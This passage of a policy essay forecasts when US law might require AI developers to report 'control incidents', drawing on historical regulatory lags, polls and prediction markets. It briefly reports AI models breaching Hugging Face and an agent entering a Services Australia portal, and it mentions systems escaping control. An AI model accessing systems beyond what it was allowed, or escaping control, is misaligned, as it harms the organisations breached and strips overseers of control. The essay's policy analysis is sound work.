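Developers have reason to worry. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state sued even though the breach was too minor to fall under its reporting law. OpenAI had already published a technical report on the attack, and the warnings the company had missed are relevant to whether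 the harm was foreseeable.

Criminal charges look less likely in the United States. The main American law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission, and Fischer and Presta note that no clearly responsible party can be identified when an AI system acts by itself. Australia's prime minister had raised the possibility of charges, but OpenAI and Anthropic both still published new cases in the autumn. Nobody outside the companies can tell how many cases they withheld.

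A safe harbor could keep incident reports from being used as evidence in lawsuits while still letting victims sue on other evidence, as Congress did for official air crash reports in 1934. This would be harder with AI agents because the developer often holds nearly all the evidence. Services Australia, for example, learned from an OpenAI email that an agent had been inside its portal. If a safe harbor had covered that email and the logs behind it, the agency might have had little evidence to support a claim.

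## What the historical record predicts for AI reporting

In early December 2026, no federal law clearly required AI developers to report control incidents. The history of earlier industries gives a rough guide to how soon that might change, and the likely timing differs for each kind of disclosure.

| Outcome | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| A binding federal duty to report AI incidents | 35% by the end of 2027, 55% by the end of 2028 |
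| A common format for incident reports | 50% by the end of 2030 |
| A common format for system cards | 15% by the end of 2030 |

For the first estimate, a signed statute or a final regulation counts even if it has not yet taken effect. For the other two, the condition is that most frontier developers report the same items, defined in the same way. All three estimates are based on a few cases and several judgements, and different judgements would change them a good deal.

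### From crisis to mandate

The table below shows how many months passed from when each crisis became public to when a law was signed or, for TWA Flight 514, when the FAA opened its reporting program.

| Crisis | Response | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Stock market crash, October 1929 | Securities Act, May 1933 | 43 |
| Elixir sulfanilamide, October 1937 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 1938 | 8 |
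| Thalidomide in the US, July 1962 | Drug law, October 1962 | 3 |
| TWA Flight 514, December 1974 | FAA reporting program, spring 1975 | 5 |
| Bhopal, December 1984 | Community right-to-know law, October 1986 | 22 |
| Enron's bankruptcy, December 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, July 2002 | 8 |

The lags are 3, 5, 8, 8, 22 and 43 months, so the median is 8. Eight months after the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is March 2027.

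That date is too early, because nearly five months have passed without a federal duty, and thalidomide and TWA 514 had both produced a response by this stage. The other four lags have a median of 15 months, which points to October 2027. The FAA's program after TWA 514 was also voluntary, and NASA replaced it 16 months after the crash. Using NASA's date raises the median of all six lags to 12 months, but adding TWA 514 to the four longer lags raises their median only from 15 months to 16.

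Congress acted fastest when most of the design work was already done. Drug bills were already before it in 1937 and 1962, and after Enron it could amend a system that dated from the 1930s. AI resembles these cases more than it resembles the 1929 crash. A House bill that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities dates from June 25, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), almost four weeks before OpenAI admitted that its models had caused the breach.

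### Adjusting for crises that led nowhere

Every crisis in the table led to a law or a program, so the median measures how long a successful response takes but not how often crises lead to one.

It is easy to find crises that did not lead to new laws. In 2015 journalists revealed that ExxonMobil had spent decades casting doubt on global warming, which its own scientists had modelled since the late 1970s. The scandal had no visible effect on American climate policy, according to Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026), a review of a book by the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee. Nearly four years after FTX collapsed, the main bill on crypto markets was still not law. In October, traders gave it little chance of passing, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts the U.S. Clarity Act's odds of passage at just 5%* (2026).

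Nobody has a full list of such failures, so the forecast needs an assumption.

Assumption: half of all crises like this one eventually lead to a federal mandate, with the same spread of lags as the six successes.

Out of 100 such crises, 50 would lead to a mandate, and a third of those, about 17, would do so within five months. AI is now in the same position as the remaining 83, which would still have no mandate. Another 17 would get one by the end of 2027, so the chance for any one of the 83 is 17 ÷ 83, or 20%. By the end of 2028, 25 of the 83 would have one, or 30%.

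| Assumed share of crises that lead to a mandate | Chance by end of 2027 | Chance by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9% | 14% |
| 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 75% | 33% | 50% |
| 100% | 50% | 75% |

The estimate for 2027 ranges from 9% to 50%, depending on a number that nobody has measured. To choose a row, readers must judge how closely the 2026 incidents resemble the crises that led Congress to act before.

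### Whether the 2026 incidents count as a crisis

The Hugging Face breach fits Birkland's idea of a focusing event fairly well. It was sudden, it showed that worse harm was possible, and politicians learned of it at about the same time as everyone else. Two days after OpenAI's admission, House members unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

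A crisis can also move a law forward even if nobody dies. In early June 2013 the European Union's data protection bill was stalled by more than 3,000 amendments. Days later Edward Snowden's leaks showed that American intelligence had been collecting ordinary people's data from technology companies. The European Parliament passed the bill nine months later, with only ten members voting against it.

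Congress's response is the best evidence against calling the events of 2026 a crisis. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In September 1962, by contrast, two months after the thalidomide story broke, a strengthened drug bill was weeks from becoming law. That comparison is imperfect because newspapers in 1962 could print photographs of injured children, whereas a breached statistics portal has no such victims.

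Voters were not demanding action either. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a *New York Times*/Siena poll in which less than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centers as their most important issue. This probably matters less than it seems, since few disclosure laws have been election issues. The drug bill of the 1930s passed even though it appeared on the *Times*'s front page only once in five years.

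Culpepper and Lee offer a better test than counting victims. They argue that scandals change policy on "hard" issues, where voters know they don't know enough to have a firm view. On "easy" issues, people have already taken sides and interpret the scandal to fit their beliefs. After FTX failed, 31% of Democrats but only 14% of Republicans blamed a lack of regulation.

AI still looks like a hard issue by this test. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a September poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 17% of both Trump and Harris voters were almost certain that it would. That may change, since Trump has blamed Democrats for public concern about AI and called it a "SICK conspiracy" that pleases only China. Prospect also points out that Culpepper and Lee's most convincing examples are at least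 ten years old, and that a more divided media may have since weakened the effect of any scandal.

Measuring the time to legislation from the date of the incidents may also be a mistake. After the 2008 financial crisis, Senate Republicans were still blocking the Dodd-Frank Act, a major banking law, in April 2010. Senator Carl Levin then questioned Goldman Sachs executives for 11 hours about emails in which staff disparaged products the bank was selling to its own clients. The blockade ended almost immediately, and the law passed within three months. AI hearings could have similar material. Lau and colleagues note a *New York Times* report that, to keep releases on schedule, OpenAI's executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing.

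On balance, the 2026 incidents were a real crisis but milder than any of the six in the table. That would suggest a success rate below 50%, but other conditions are unusually favourable. The hospital associations fought public error reports, whereas the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for a slower pace of development. Supporters of regulation are also already organised. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signers demanded binding federal standards (ARI, 2026). The co-signers included Consumer Reports, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and Public Citizen, which had fought in court for the workplace chemical rule forty years earlier.

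The election also makes a law more likely. The morning after, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and 261 in the House. They would then need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Hashim expects a strong AI law in the first few months of 2027, close to the simple eight-month median. But overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives, so a law probably needs Trump's signature. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, also think that the pressure to deliver results voters can feel will probably divide the Democrats.

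These conditions justify using the 75% row, which gives 33% by the end of 2027 and 50% by the end of 2028. The estimates at the start of the section are 35% for 2027, which is rounded up, and 55% for 2028, which is higher than the row's figure because two years leave time for a worse incident.

### From mandate to common format

| Regime | Mandate or program | Common format | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
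| Company accounts | 1933–34 | 1973 | About 40 |
| Drug labels | 1938 | 1979 | 41 |
| Chemical data sheets | 1983 | 2012 | 29 |
| Nutrition labels | 1990 | 1994 | 4 |
| Air accident reports | 1926 | 1928 | 2 |
| Toxic releases | 1986 | From the start, with varying estimation methods | 0 |
| Aviation near misses | 1976 | From the start | 0 |

The median is four years, but it is a poor guide because four regimes took four years or less and the other three took at least 29. In the four fast cases, officials either set the format themselves or converted the reports into it. In the three slow cases, regulators left most of the format to companies or their accountants.

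Incident reports could easily join the fast group. Developers would send them to a government office, which could sort them into standard categories as NASA's analysts do. NIST, the NSA and CISA have already published definitions. Hoefer explains that a shared record would also be useful to people outside government, because evaluators would learn what behaviour to test for and insurers would learn which controls reduce risk.

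The 50% estimate for a common incident format by the end of 2030 combines two cases. If a federal duty exists by the end of 2028, the chance is perhaps 70%. Most of the fast regimes needed two years or less, but Congress might leave the form to developers. Without a federal duty, the chance is perhaps 30%, through a New York form that other states copy or voluntary use of the federal definitions.

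Chance = (0.55 × 0.7) + (0.45 × 0.3) = 0.52

System cards look more like company accounts, because developers write them, choose the tests and have reputations at stake in the results. None of the three slow regimes had a compulsory common format within ten years. With so few cases, statisticians often avoid a forecast of zero by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives one success in five cases, or 20%. The estimate of 15% is lower because AI safety has no common unit like the dollar.

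AI reports have perhaps a 40% chance of sharing common headings by 2030, and are much less likely to have comparable results. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would have required model cards under uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Drug labels have had common headings since 1979, but readers still cannot safely compare side-effect rates between drugs.

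### How AI differs from earlier industries

AI disclosure involves very few companies. Only six signed the White House accord, while the SEC had to deal with thousands of brokers, so the main developers could agree on a form in one meeting. But agreements between competitors carry legal risks. In September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' coordinated slowdown broke antitrust law. Congress protected companies from such claims when they shared information about the Year 2000 problem, and an AI reporting law could do the same.

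AI products also change much faster. The 1979 drug label format lasted 27 years, but an AI test can go out of date within months. However, developers issue a new card with each major model, so they and regulators have several chances a year to improve the format, compared with one a year for company accounts.

The measurements are unsettled. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposals for governing advanced AI and found that policymakers would have to build much of what the proposals depend on, including definitions of dangerous thresholds and institutions to assess models. California has started on those institutions. In September, Governor Newsom signed two laws that set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. As Graham observed, accountants and auditors eventually gained an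 interest in preserving financial reporting, and AI auditors might gain a similar interest in AI reporting.

Opponents of reporting rules in the earlier industries had no argument like the one that regulating AI would help China. In September, Trump wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The China argument is weak against incident reporting alone, but Congress may attach a reporting duty to a licensing bill that opponents can attack as helping China.

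The greatest difference is that with AI there may be no second attempt. Securities disclosure improved after 1929, after the conglomerates' collapse and after Enron because the country was still able to fix the rules. A sufficiently powerful AI system that escaped control might not leave anyone able to do that. Time may also be short. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. If that is right, a reporting duty that starts in October 2027 could easily come too late.

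### The debate over warning shots

People who study AI risk use "warning shot" for an event that alarms society early enough to prevent something worse. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay that favours halting the development of more general AI, lists eight conditions for a warning shot to work. Its examples include pandemics and attacks on infrastructure, but the conditions can also be applied to the 2026 incidents.

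| Condition | The 2026 incidents |
|---|---|
| Likely to happen | Met |
| Early enough to allow a response | Probably met |
| Visceral | Weak, with no visible victims |
| Sudden | Met by the Hugging Face breach, less so by the slow run of later disclosures |
| Unexpected | Met for most of the public |
| Clearly caused by AI | Met, because developers confirmed it |
| Turns people against AI development | Partly met |
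| A policy response is ready | Met for incident reporting |

An incident may do little to prompt new rules if the public barely feels it. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security community. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline, never reached the pipeline's controls, yet it led to panic buying and drew in the White House. An AI incident that closed petrol stations for a week might therefore move Congress more than a far more sophisticated one that didn't disrupt daily life.

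The essay concludes that perhaps no warning shot will produce an adequate response, and that policymakers should therefore act now. Its standard for an adequate response is high, since governments would have to restrain AI development. A reporting duty would be a much smaller burden on companies, so a weaker warning could be enough.

*Warning shots*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, agrees that nobody should wait but rejects the idea that people must die before governments will act. It argues that past disasters are the wrong comparison because politicians could usually ignore those risks without endangering themselves, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill them too. It prefers the comparison with nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had detonated one. That example is less reassuring than it sounds, because governments that understood the danger raced to build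 the bomb, and the post itself notes that the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on the details of disarmament.

Policy analysts disagree about how much more it will take for AI reporting rules to become standard. The forecaster Nate Silver thinks one major AI disruption to a system such as banking or aviation would shift opinion very quickly, though he has only medium confidence in this. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, wants mandatory reporting and powers to investigate in place "before the next major incident". The journalist Kelsey Piper argues that people in the AI industry underestimate how fast Congress can move.

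Forecasting sites offer only indirect evidence. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of mandatory federal safety checks for AI models before January 20, 2029, at 25%, as shown on Metaculus' *Will AI foundation model reporting requirements remain in place in the US* (2025). By June 2026 the forecast had risen to 35%, according to the list of related questions beside a Metaculus question on compulsory evaluations for catastrophic risk. Both forecasts predate the breach and the election, and safety checks are a heavier burden than incident reports, so a 55% chance of a reporting duty by a similar date is consistent with them.

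Manifold's *Will the US implement AI incident reporting requirements by 2028?* covers nearly the right question and gives an 83% chance. But it uses play money, has very few traders, and has barely moved since 2024. In May, a busier Manifold market, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, gave a 26% chance of any new federal AI safety requirement, including incident reporting, during 2026.

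### Dates that would change the estimates

| Date | What to look for | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | New York's and Illinois's incident-reporting duties take effect | A standard New York form would raise the chance of a common incident format to about 60% |
| January 2027 | The new Congress meets, and California's incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, starts work on new AI safety laws | Early hearings with AI executives would raise the federal estimates, while a Democratic split over rival bills would lower them |
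| March 31, 2027 | Eight months have passed since the breach | If either chamber has passed a bill with a reporting duty, the 2027 estimate should rise to about 60% |
| August 2027 | Congress leaves for its summer recess | If no such bill has reached either floor, the 2027 estimate should fall to about 15% |
| During 2027 | California publishes its first anonymous summary of incidents | A report of no incidents would strengthen the case for a wider definition |
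| During 2027 | Australia's government introduces its AI safety law | Adopting the American definition of a control incident would favour a common format |

The White House's task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by an earlier deadline, December 31, 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This will test how much the White House can achieve without a statute. If all the developers comply, Congress may see less need for a law, but the auditors will also need something consistent to check.

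A deadly incident could happen at any time and would outweigh everything in the table. It would make a federal law much more likely, but would not necessarily lead to a better reporting format. Congress might choose licensing or a ban and leave the format to an agency, as it left company accounts to the SEC in 1934.
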